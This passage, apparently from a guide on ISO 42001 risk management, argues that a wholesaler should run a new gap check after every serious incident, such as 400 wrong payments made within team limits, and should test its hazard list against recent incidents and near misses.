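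An incident should trigger a new gap check even if nobody broke a rule. The ISO standards require corrective action after a "nonconformity", which 42001 defines as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. If the wholesaler made 400 wrong payments while all three teams met their limits, a manager could argue that there was no nonconformity and nothing to correct. Another clause of 42001 should cover this case, because it requires a review when a risk treatment isn't effective. The wholesaler could avoid the argument by requiring a new check after every serious incident.

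After each incident, somebody should also test the previous check by looking up whether the hazard and its cause were already on the list. If 8 of the last 10 incidents and near misses were there, the list probably covers most of what commonly goes wrong. This test is less affected by blind spots the teams share, since a faulty invoice can occur whether or not either team thought of it. It gives little information about rare disasters, because ten incidents are unlikely to include one.
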